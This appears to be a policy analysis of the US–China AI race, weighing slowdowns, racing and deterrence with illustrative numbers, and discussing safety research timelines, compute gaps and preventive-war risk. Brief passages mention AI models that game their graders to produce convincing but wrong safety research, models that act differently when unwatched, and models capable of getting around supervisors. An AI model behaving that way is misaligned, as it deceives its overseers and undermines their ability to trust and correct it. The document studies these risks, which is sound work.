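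Safety research extends the range of AI capabilities that developers can handle safely. Testing and forecasting help them judge how close the frontier is to the edge of that range, and restraint means holding the frontier back when it gets too close. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak flashlight for finding the slime and a lamp for melting it, but they also have to be willing to stand still while the lamp works.

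Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the model to argue that racing makes much safety research less useful. Many researchers work on detecting dangerous abilities or hidden goals, but a developer that cannot stop without falling behind gains little from learning that its next AI system is dangerous.

The model treats capability as a single quantity and safety as all or nothing, and Carlsmith admits both simplifications. Nobody knows where the edge of the range is, either. But even with invented numbers, the model shows what underlies disagreements about speed.

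Say that today's AI is at level 0, developers can handle anything up to level 3, and superintelligence is level 10. At full speed the frontier rises by two levels a year and the safety range by one, so the frontier leaves the range after three years, at level 6. The effect of halving the speed depends on what makes safety research advance:

| Safety research advances with | Full speed | Half speed |
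|---|---|---|
| Time alone | Unsafe after 3 years, at level 6 | Never unsafe |
| Better models alone | Unsafe after 3 years, at level 6 | Unsafe after 6 years, at level 6 |
| Both equally | Unsafe after 3 years, at level 6 | Still safe at level 10, after 10 years |

A slowdown only postpones the danger if progress in safety research depends only on better models, but prevents it if progress depends only on time. These cases look the same when AI development runs at full speed, so we could not learn which is true by watching a race.

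### Twice the speed, half the time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that faster development gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation before the next one arrives, so they know less about it by then. This is a reply to people who want to move fast, who often say that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and it holds even if they are right about that.

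The middle row of the table therefore holds only if researchers learn nothing from a second six months with the same model. This is a stronger claim than that safety research needs good models.

The value of those extra months depends on how much researchers would learn in them. Suppose there are five risky levels on the way to superintelligence. Each starts with an 8% chance of disaster, and six months of research on that level's models halves it to 4%. A race that spends six months at each level has an overall risk of 18.5%. If another six months at each level would halve the risk again, the total falls by about nine percentage points, to 9.6%. But if researchers find nearly everything in the first six months and the next six reduce the risk at each level only from 4% to 3.5%, the total falls by about two points, to 16.3%.

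Researchers plausibly make the easiest discoveries first, which suggests that the first months of a slowdown would be worth much more than the later ones. No study has measured this for AI.

Some of the work needed between generations of AI is political and social. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws, public debate and agreements between governments take time, and that better AI can speed them up only a little. Without them, people might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, even if those systems do exactly what their users ask.

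### Does safety research need the newest models?

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* examined this question using 521 AI safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. An AI model assessed how much each one's central result depended on the most advanced systems of its time, and classified 477 of them. Of those 477, 13 (2.7%) needed the most advanced systems. Another 32.9% benefited from more capable models but could have established their main point without the best ones. The remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none.

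The most cited work depended on capable models more often, with 7.3% needing the best models and 47.9% benefiting from them. None of the theoretical work needed frontier models, but 8.9% of the work on supervising AI systems that might misbehave did. That makes sense, because a model too weak to get around its supervisors is a poor test of supervision.

These figures are strong evidence against the idea that safety research would stop if companies stopped building better models. They don't show that the research didn't need past progress, since a model well behind the best in 2025 was still far more capable than anything available in 2019. The share of work that needed only weak models or none fell from 88% before 2023 to 61% in 2023, probably because good chatbots gave researchers something new to study, and then hardly changed. Researchers could evidently do a lot with models a few years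 old, though in a pause of several decades they might run out of things to learn from them.

Bostrom advises moving quickly and pausing only just before deployment, based on a detailed guess about the pace of safety research. He assumes that once developers have the finished system, safety research advances very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and more slowly for several years before almost stopping. On these assumptions, a year of delay just before deployment is worth more than a year of delay now. The assumptions are reasonable, but no data support the lengths of the periods. The plan also requires a company or government to stop when the pressure to continue is greatest.

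### When AI does the safety research

AI companies hope to have AI systems do most of the alignment research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, shares much of this hope because human researchers are few and slow. But he argues that AI systems need time to do the research too. Even a million copies of a model would do only half as much research if the next generation arrived in three months instead of six.

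A racing company could make up the difference by using more computing power for safety. If it moved twice as fast but raised the share of its computers working on safety from 10% to 20%, it would get as much safety research done per generation as before, except for experiments that cannot be hurried. But a race gives companies a reason to lower that share, since chips used for safety can't be used for getting ahead. OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team that planned to build an automated alignment researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the company did not keep the pledge, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

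The AI systems doing the research also have to be trustworthy. A model that has learned to get high marks from its graders might produce safety research that looks convincing but is wrong.

Anyone who expects little from automated research needs a far longer slowdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use the time to make some humans more intelligent and have them solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, since the enhanced humans would still think at biological speed. Copying human brains into computers could produce faster researchers, but he thinks the technology is far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. A two-year pause could therefore be quite valuable if automated research works, but nearly worthless otherwise.

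### How fast the risk has to fall

A delay is justified only if it reduces the risk of losing control by enough to outweigh the harm done in the meantime. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilization at roughly 0.1%. He calculates that even if a safe superintelligence would immediately end both dangers, another year's delay is worth it for someone concerned mainly with future generations if it cuts the risk of losing control by about 0.1 percentage points. For someone concerned only with people now alive, the reduction would have to be about 1 percentage point.

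Bostrom's models use a death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times Carlsmith's 0.75%. Carlsmith's figure is more accurate for a short delay, since most people now alive will not die for decades. If the initial risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is zero with his death rate but nearly five years with Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith thinks a reduction of this size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 1% should doubt this judgment, because halving that risk in a year would remove only half a percentage point. He criticizes advocates of a pause who treat a risk of 1% or less as reason enough to pause without asking how quickly a pause would reduce it. He is equally critical of opponents who admit that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but have no plan for that case.

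### The jump after a pause

A pause could also be followed by very fast progress, because companies could then use both the chips that Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder" and any better algorithms found in the meantime. This build-up is known as an overhang. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

In the invented example, the frontier rises two levels a year, so researchers have six months at each level. Suppose the world pauses for two years, and development then goes four times as fast until it catches up eight months later. Researchers have had two years and eight months, the same as without the pause, but they have spent two years of it on old models and only about six weeks at each new level. If studying new models is what matters, the pause has made things worse.

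This is the best argument against a pause that simply ends, but it depends on development catching up completely, which may not happen. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly in a pause, because fewer people would work on them and researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Governments could also limit the number of chips, as some versions of Plan A would. He also thinks it is a mistake to imagine one long pause followed by a resumed race, and would rather have safety standards that a developer must meet before each new level of capability. Even a company with a warehouse full of idle chips would then have to stop and pass the next test.

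The standards would work only while nobody could get around them. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. If the halving time were five months, the low end of the estimate's range, the project with a tenth would catch up in only about 17 months. He concludes that a pause could feasibly last a few years but probably not several decades.

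### How much time a lead represents

A country that slows down alone has only until a rival catches up, which could take less time than its lead suggests. Carlsmith notes that AI systems doing AI research could make algorithms improve faster than they have so far. A rival that used such systems would close the gap sooner.

How much time a lead leaves for safety work depends on how fast the follower can move. Suppose an American company is eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals, meaning that at their current pace they would need eight months to match its present models. If they learn to use AI to double their speed, they will need only four months, and an American company that planned to use half its lead for safety work would get two. If the Chinese companies stay at their current pace, perhaps because they have too few chips to run many AI researchers, the full eight months remain.

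Faster AI research would also leave the leader less time for its own safety work. If AI doubled the pace at which a company's models improved, the company would have to halve that pace to give its safety researchers as much time with each generation as before.

AI would speed up safety research too, so safety researchers might need less time. But AI may help most with tasks where a program can check the answer, and much of safety research is harder to check, since no score can establish that a model is honest when nobody is watching. If AI speeds up the checkable work more than the rest, the capability frontier will advance faster than the safety range, even if every company keeps its present share of researchers on safety.

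## What a lead is worth and whether it would provoke war

A leader can reasonably spend its whole lead on safety if coming second is nearly as good as coming first, but very little of it if the winner takes everything. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how much better it is to come first than second, as well as on the danger of losing control.

A lead in AI gives a country power over its rivals only if the country stays ahead, turns its better AI into weapons or industrial strength, and then overcomes a rival that has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what believers in a decisive advantage expect AGI to provide: attacks that nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear missiles, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating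 the rival's politics.

### A single breakthrough or a long lead

Some people think one new capability could be enough to disarm a rival. An AI that found every Chinese submarine, or shut down the computers that pass on launch orders, might let its owner do this in hours. A lead of a few weeks would then be decisive. Others think the leader would need far better technology in nearly every field, and in large quantities, which would require a lead of many years.

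Katzke and Futerman oppose racing and think the argument for it requires something close to a single breakthrough. If military power improved gradually, a rival could keep up with its own AI, or see its defeat coming and interfere. They cite a 2023 study of electricity, AI and military change by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that technologies with this many uses tend to spread gradually through whole economies and that a country can stay competitive without being at the forefront. On this view, China could be several months behind in AI models without losing much military strength.

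The political scientist James Fearon, in the same RAND collection, gives practical reasons for delay. An AI may come up with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but people still have to build the factories, and an army that adopts the drones has to make thousands of decisions about how to use them. The people involved want different things, and a smarter AI does not resolve their disagreements. This objection would be weaker if AI systems also ran the factories and did the military staff work.

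The best argument that a lead could be decisive is that AI could speed up research. The leader would then make as much progress each month as used to take several, until the follower reached the same point. The table below applies this to the shortest, average and longest gaps between the best American and Chinese models since 2023, as measured by Epoch AI, a research group.

| Lead | Research 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
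|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 year of progress | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 7 months | 1.8 years | 5.8 years | 17.5 years |
| 14 months | 3.5 years | 11.7 years | 35 years |

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the Gulf War, where the technology gap was 20 to 30 years. Only the longest lead combined with the fastest research would produce a gap that large. With the average lead, research would have to be about 34 times as fast to open a 20-year gap.

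These are years of invention, and countries also have to build what they invent. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article, reports that a new data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 months in the United States. A seven-month lead would be over before either country had finished a new data center. Software is the main exception, because a cyberattack needs no factory. If a single breakthrough can decide the contest, it will probably be in software.

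### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, even though America has thousands more warheads. Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear states to an auction, which is won by the side willing to run the greater risk.

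To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Say a state has 100 hidden weapons on submarines, trucks and aircraft, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
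| 99.99% | 99% |

Katzke and Futerman suggest that the risk of losing even one major city is enough to deter the United States. If so, an attack that is 99.9% effective might not be enough, and no country could test one in advance. The defender could also add decoys or move its forces at random, and an AI cannot predict random choices that are kept secret.

Real failures would not be independent, though. One flaw in the command system might disable every weapon at once, and one good decoy might save dozens. Fearon replies that states can cut command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and can use printed tables of random codes. No amount of computing power can break such codes if they are used properly. He adds that disabling the communications would work only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

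He thinks a perfect missile shield would be even harder to achieve. A rival could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country. Concern about American missile defense seems to have contributed to Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

A government could take some of these countermeasures fairly quickly, such as disconnecting computers, but others, such as building new submarines, would take years. If the leader's AI produced a decade of military progress in one year, the rival might know exactly what it needed and still not have it in time. Fearon's case is therefore strongest if the lead grows slowly.

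Rendall and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers that sensible discussion of policy is impossible if we let ourselves imagine any power at all, including control of people's minds. He also thinks such powers would be a poor reason to race, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. That is a good reply to people who want to race, but it does not show that superintelligence would lack these powers.

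A country could gain a lot by coming first even if nuclear deterrence held. It would be richer, it could push harder on matters its rival cared less about, and it might defeat countries that have no nuclear weapons. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lead defeats deterrence and the winner takes all, which is a winner's advantage of 1 on the scale used in the earlier game. Otherwise the advantage is 0.3. The average is then

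0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

If the chance of defeating deterrence is 50%, the average is 0.65. Someone can doubt most claims about wonder weapons and still think coming first is quite valuable.

Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could become a threat in their own right. If he is right about deterrence, winning the race is worth less, which makes racing a worse gamble if the danger of losing control is unchanged.

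### How far ahead the United States is

By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more recently estimated the gap at about 6.5 months, according to the Russian technology report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* from ServerNews. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, so either country could have something better in its laboratories.

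The gap may also be larger in some skills than in others. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was well behind the latest American models in cyber capabilities (Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). If hacking is the fastest way to turn a lead into military power, the gap in cyber capabilities matters more than the average gap.

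America's lead in computing power is much larger. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training AI. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, while their Chinese counterparts would spend $102 billion.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest, but it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies roughly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028. The gap between the countries will narrow but not close this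 decade, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the report.

China mainly needs chips, since it is much closer to the United States in electricity and buildings. Világgazdaság, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China has 24 gigawatts of working data center capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, and that Chinese developers are building or have announced about 50 more. But Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's, so a Chinese data center would do only 40% as much computing with the same power supply.

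China depends heavily on chips designed in the United States. The Institute for Progress expects China's total computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% of it coming from American-designed chips. This includes legal imports, smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

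None of these totals is exact. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described two independent estimates that both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a lot of uncertainty. The later figure may differ partly because of growth and partly because the estimates counted different things. In the older data set used in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%, but the data set covered only a small part of the world's total.

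### Copying and theft

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, partly explains how the United States could have 16 times China's computing power and be only about six months ahead. Heffernan reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage would normally give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. China has denied American accusations that its companies use distillation maliciously. Epoch AI notes that developers with fewer chips can also copy published methods or find better ones themselves.

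If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, the 13-month lead works out to about 3.25 months per doubling. A policy that let China halve the 16-fold gap would then shorten the US lead by about three months before accounting for distillation, or a month and a half after accounting for it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warns that three million Nvidia H200 chips in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

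Stealing a finished model would close the gap in quality at once, but the thief would still need chips to run it. Kokotajlo's rough rule is that ten times the computing power makes research three times as fast, so a 16-fold advantage in computing power would make it about 3.7 times as fast. Even if both countries had the same AI models doing research, the United States could therefore pull ahead again if it kept its next models from being stolen.

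Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, argues that stopping distillation and chip smuggling could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If research were ten times as fast, a 24-month lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old pace, close to the Gulf War gap. The same policy might also convince Beijing that it was running out of time.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that America's advantage in chips should last if AI starts to accelerate its own development this decade, but accepts that China will be in a strong position if this doesn't happen until the 2030s. A long negotiated slowdown could therefore benefit China unless the agreement also limited the number of chips.

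### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman call their argument against racing the Manhattan Trap. They accept two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. They argue that the losing state therefore has a reason to attack before the leader builds it, because its nuclear weapons protect it now but may not once the leader has superintelligence. It might use a limited strike or a cyberattack, hoping to avoid a full nuclear war.

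They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger, and consider none of them satisfactory:

- The rival may not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it has no reason to race, so the leader has no need to.
- The leader may hide its progress. But its energy use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers would probably give it away.
- The rival may think it can still win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

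The leader gains little by racing if spies can steal its work and help the rival keep up, but a rival that cannot steal the work may see an attack as its only remaining option. Moving all the work to one guarded site would help keep spies out, but would also give an attacker a single target.

The first answer on the list is too hasty. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to "wake up" later, and a country might want to get well ahead before its rival reacted. But the rival would then find itself far behind, perhaps with only a few months left to act.

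In the trap, the loser would have a motive for war, but a government needs more than a motive to start one. In the earlier invented example about deterrence, China should attack only if it thinks the chance of American domination is above about 37%. That chance depends on each step from AI to conquest. A Chinese official might give the American lead a 70% chance of surviving theft and copying, a 50% chance of producing the necessary weapons in time, and a 30% chance of then defeating China's nuclear deterrent. Multiplying these gives about 10%, far below the threshold for an attack. An official who puts all three at 90% gets 73% and should attack.

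The core of the argument is sound. If estimates of the value of coming first are high enough to make almost any risk look worthwhile, they also make an attack by the losing side look worthwhile. Americans who use high estimates to justify racing can't consistently assume that China will use low ones.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

States have sometimes gone to war because they feared what a rival was about to become. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose strategic desperation led it into a disastrous war. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over missiles that would have changed the balance of power. According to AI Frontiers, President Kennedy put the chance that the standoff would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

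Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that China would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or expect an attack to fail. Mueller adds that Beijing might prefer to let the Americans build superintelligence first, then steal or copy their work and put it to better use. It might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private American company. A leader who believed any of this would favor espionage over an attack.

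A RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash sets out the conditions that would make preventive war over AGI more or less likely. It considers attacks meant to secure the advantage for the attacker as well as attacks meant to deny it to a rival. Winning the race would therefore not necessarily end the danger, since the first country to get AGI might strike to keep others from catching up. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses the term "preventive military action" instead of "preventive war", which also covers limited strikes. In the newsletter Import AI's summary, the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

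Burdette and Mueller also wrote, with two co-authors, a July 2025 article on six ways AI could cause a major war. Its title includes the judgment that it "Probably Won't". The article does not contradict the Manhattan Trap, which assumes that both governments already hold the relevant beliefs. As evidence that a lead could provoke war, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about racing to advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly went to war directly. War games are weak evidence, because nobody dies in them and the players know that advanced AI is the subject.

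A preventive attack seems unlikely while leaders remain unsure what superintelligence would do. It would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself and the other side could not keep up.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan is the most plausible way for competition over AI to become violent, because China and the United States already have another reason to fight there. Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race could help turn a crisis into a war. Mueller adds that in such a war, either side might attack the other's AI facilities to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had not caused the war.

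Stopping Taiwan's chip exports would be a poor way to halt an American project that was nearly finished. Existing data centers would keep working, so the United States would keep its present advantage for some time. China would also lose many of the chips it relies on. A blockade would do more damage if superintelligence were still many years away and depended on chips not yet made.

AI could also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, but he expects AI to favor defenders overall, since an attacker has to move forward and expose itself. His comparison with an auction is less reassuring, because it implies that the more both governments care about Taiwan, the more nuclear risk they may be willing to run. Taiwan's importance to AI gives both of them more reason to care.

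### Would faster development be safer?

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development that rivals could track would shorten that period. AGI might then help governments predict how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions, which could prevent some misunderstandings.

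Her conclusion depends on how much moving faster raises the yearly risk of war. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years with a 0.5% chance of war each year, the total risk is 9.5%. If it lasts five years, the total falls to 4.9% at a yearly risk of 1%, but rises to 14.1% at 3%. A period a quarter as long is therefore safer only if the yearly risk rises less than about fourfold.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote for the same collection, expects speed to add a great deal of danger. The Cold War superpowers had years to work out the ideas and agreements that kept them from fighting, while AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike at once, even with poor information. Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain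 period will be short anyway, and speeding up would shorten it only slightly.

She also relies on governments being able to see roughly how their rivals are doing, and admits that the more open side could end up at a disadvantage. Even perfect information would prevent only the wars that start from misunderstanding. If Fearon is right, openness would calm both sides by showing that neither can disarm the other. But if the United States really were a year from dominating China, clear evidence would give Beijing a better reason to attack than rumors would.

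### Why beliefs matter as much as facts

Chinese leaders would have a motive to attack only if they expected American AI to disarm China, and that motive would be the same whether or not it could. Mueller therefore thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast AGI is really approaching.

A government can raise those expectations without becoming any stronger. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's 2024 essay calling for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese and Russian officials could easily read this as a threat, whether or not the technology could ever deliver such superiority.

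Secret cyberattacks make beliefs still less reliable. Rendall and colleagues worry that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems, and so overestimate its own strength. Fearon sees a possible benefit, since a general who can't be sure his own systems will work has less reason to start a complicated attack.

Import AI describes the resulting dilemma for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack a rival's projects, but keeping quiet would leave them unprepared. Rendall and colleagues note that the complacency that makes preventive war less likely also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

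False beliefs about American AI could be dangerous without anyone planning an attack. If Beijing came to fear a disarming strike, it might keep more missiles ready to launch at short notice, or let officers who lost contact with the capital fire them. Either step would make a mistaken launch more likely in a crisis, even if American AI could never have found the missiles.

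## How the ranking changes with the inputs

Ranking the paths requires one calculation that includes the danger of losing control, the value of a lead, the risk of war and the chance of cheating, because all four affect the choice. The example below uses invented numbers to show how much each one can change before the paths rank differently.

### An illustrative ranking

The example takes the point of view of one government, say Washington's. It values its own safe win at 1, a safe outcome with shared power at 0.8, the rival's safe win at 0, a major war at −0.7 and loss of control at −1. On the 0 to 100 scale used earlier, the rival's safe win would be at 50.

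Racing carries a 15% chance of losing control. Otherwise Washington has an 80% chance of winning, so racing is worth

0.15 × (−1) + 0.85 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.53.

A slowdown carries a 5% chance of losing control. Otherwise there is a 20% chance that China cheats and wins, and an 80% chance of shared power:

0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.558.

Deterrence carries a 10% chance of war. If there is no war, the threats are equally likely to produce an honest slowdown or to collapse into a race. An honest slowdown, in which nobody cheats, is worth 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.71. Deterrence is therefore worth

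0.1 × (−0.7) + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.53) = 0.488.

The slowdown comes first, racing is a close second and deterrence is last. But if the risk of war is 3% and everything else stays the same, deterrence rises to 0.580 and comes first. If instead the chance of losing control in a race is 7%, racing rises to 0.674 and comes first by a wide margin. The slowdown stays at 0.558, and deterrence rises to 0.553 because it sometimes ends in a race.

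Three officials who agree on every value and all but two of the probabilities could therefore still recommend three different policies. Nobody can currently estimate these risks well enough to tell 3% from 10%, or 7% from 15%.

### Break-even values

Let c be the chance that China wins by cheating. The slowdown is worth −0.05 + 0.76 × (1 − c), so it beats racing, which is worth 0.53, when c is below about 24%. If w is the chance of war, deterrence is worth 0.62 − 1.32w. It beats racing when w is below about 7% and beats the slowdown when w is below about 5%.

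The same method gives the point at which racing overtakes the slowdown for the other inputs, changing one at a time:

| Input | In the example | Racing overtakes the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Racing's chance of losing control | 15% | Below 13.4% |
| The slowdown's chance of losing control | 5% | Above 6.7% |
| Chance of winning the race | 80% | Above 83% |
| Chance that cheating hands China the win | 20% | Above 24% |
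| Value of shared power | 0.8 | Below 0.76 |
| Value of loss of control | −1 | Above −0.72 |

Most of these margins are far smaller than the disagreements among experts. The second row also shows that racing would still rank above a slowdown even if the extra time cut the risk by nearly half, from 15% to 8%.

The table omits the value of a Chinese victory because changing it barely affects this comparison. China wins 17% of the time in the race and 19% of the time in the slowdown, so a worse opinion of Chinese rule lowers the value of both paths by nearly the same amount. Racing would score higher than the slowdown only if Chinese rule were worth less than −1.4, which is worse than losing control. Anyone who argues for racing because Chinese rule would be terrible would first have to show that racing makes a Chinese victory much less likely.

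A low opinion of Chinese rule does favor deterrence, because China wins less than 8% of the time under it. If Chinese rule is worth less than about −0.62, deterrence ranks first even with a 10% chance of war. But this result generously assumes that nobody cheats on a slowdown produced by threats. If that slowdown had the same 20% chance of successful cheating, deterrence would be worth only 0.42. Even with no risk of war, it would be worth 0.544, halfway between racing and the negotiated slowdown. So if both countries would accept a slowdown anyway, threats are useful only to the extent that they prevent cheating.

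### Inputs that move together

The example leaves out a lot, including the harm done by delay and the chance that China refuses to negotiate. It also assumes that racing can't start a war. If racing had a 5% chance of doing so, the two options would be almost tied, with racing worth 0.469 and deterrence 0.460. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine which carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

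The calculation also favors the slowdown by assuming that China would be as careful if it cheated as if it complied. If cheating carried the same 15% risk of losing control as racing, the slowdown's value would fall to 0.538 and the break-even chance of cheating to 21%.

The most serious omission is that the inputs move together. If AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a huge one within months, loss of control would be more likely, a secret project would be more likely to win, and a frightened rival would be more likely to attack. If progress were gradual, all these dangers would be smaller. Changing one number at a time hides this. The table compares the original example with two invented worlds in which several inputs change together:

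| | Gradual progress | Original example | Explosive progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing's chance of losing control | 7% | 15% | 25% |
| The slowdown's chance of losing control | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Chance that cheating succeeds | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Chance of war under deterrence | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| **Value of racing** | 0.674 | 0.530 | 0.350 |
| **Value of the slowdown** | 0.668 | 0.558 | 0.368 |
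| **Value of deterrence** | 0.668 | 0.488 | 0.248 |

When only racing's risk fell to 7%, racing led by 0.116. Racing's risk is also 7% in the gradual world, but the three paths are nearly tied there because whatever makes racing safer also makes the alternatives safer. In the explosive world, the slowdown leads racing by less than it did originally. Someone who becomes more worried about AI should expect every path to look worse, but may find that their order hardly changes.

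The choice of path also affects the inputs. If the US raced and China responded by racing harder, cutting the US chance of winning from 80% to 70%, racing would be worth 0.445, slightly less than deterrence.

### Which inputs decide the published comparisons

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies that only partly match the paths here and do not include deterrence by sabotage. In Strategic Advantage, the United States or a coalition of allies races with its AI laboratories under government control. Global Moratorium slows or stops development through international control of computing power. Cooperative Development lets several developers continue under national and international rules while they build defenses against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases before dangerous AI spreads.

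Two inputs do most of the work. One is how hard alignment is, and the other is how soon AI could replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically important task. Their recommendations are roughly these:

| Time until such AI | Easy alignment | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or Moratorium | Moratorium |
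| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with much stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |

The top row has an exception. If such AI is only about three years away, a moratorium becomes more attractive even when alignment is fairly easy, because society would have little time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

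The comparison starts from rough indifference between the strategies, which Martin and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They also treat all three as feasible, although they think a moratorium would be the hardest to get governments to adopt. Readers also need to know how hard alignment is to find the right box. Suppose someone is 80% sure that it is easy. The chance of losing control is 2% in a race and 1% in a slowdown if alignment is easy, and 60% and 21% if it is hard. With the other numbers from the illustrative example, racing is worth 0.555 and the slowdown 0.558. Racing would be worth 0.14 more than the slowdown if alignment were certainly easy, but the 20% chance that it is hard is enough to cancel that advantage.

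Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article, use three questions instead. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser. He and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing. Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds. In the four without superintelligence, competition is mostly about getting AI into wide use. The other four look like this:

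| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs are hard to copy | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project, with the tightest possible chip controls. A restraint agreement is plausible but fragile. | The United States can comfortably slow down on its own so that safety work keeps up. |
| Breakthroughs are easy to copy | Race defensively and prepare for AI-enabled attacks. An agreement is hard to enforce, but both sides have more reason to want one. | Holding back makes more sense, though China might race secretly. |

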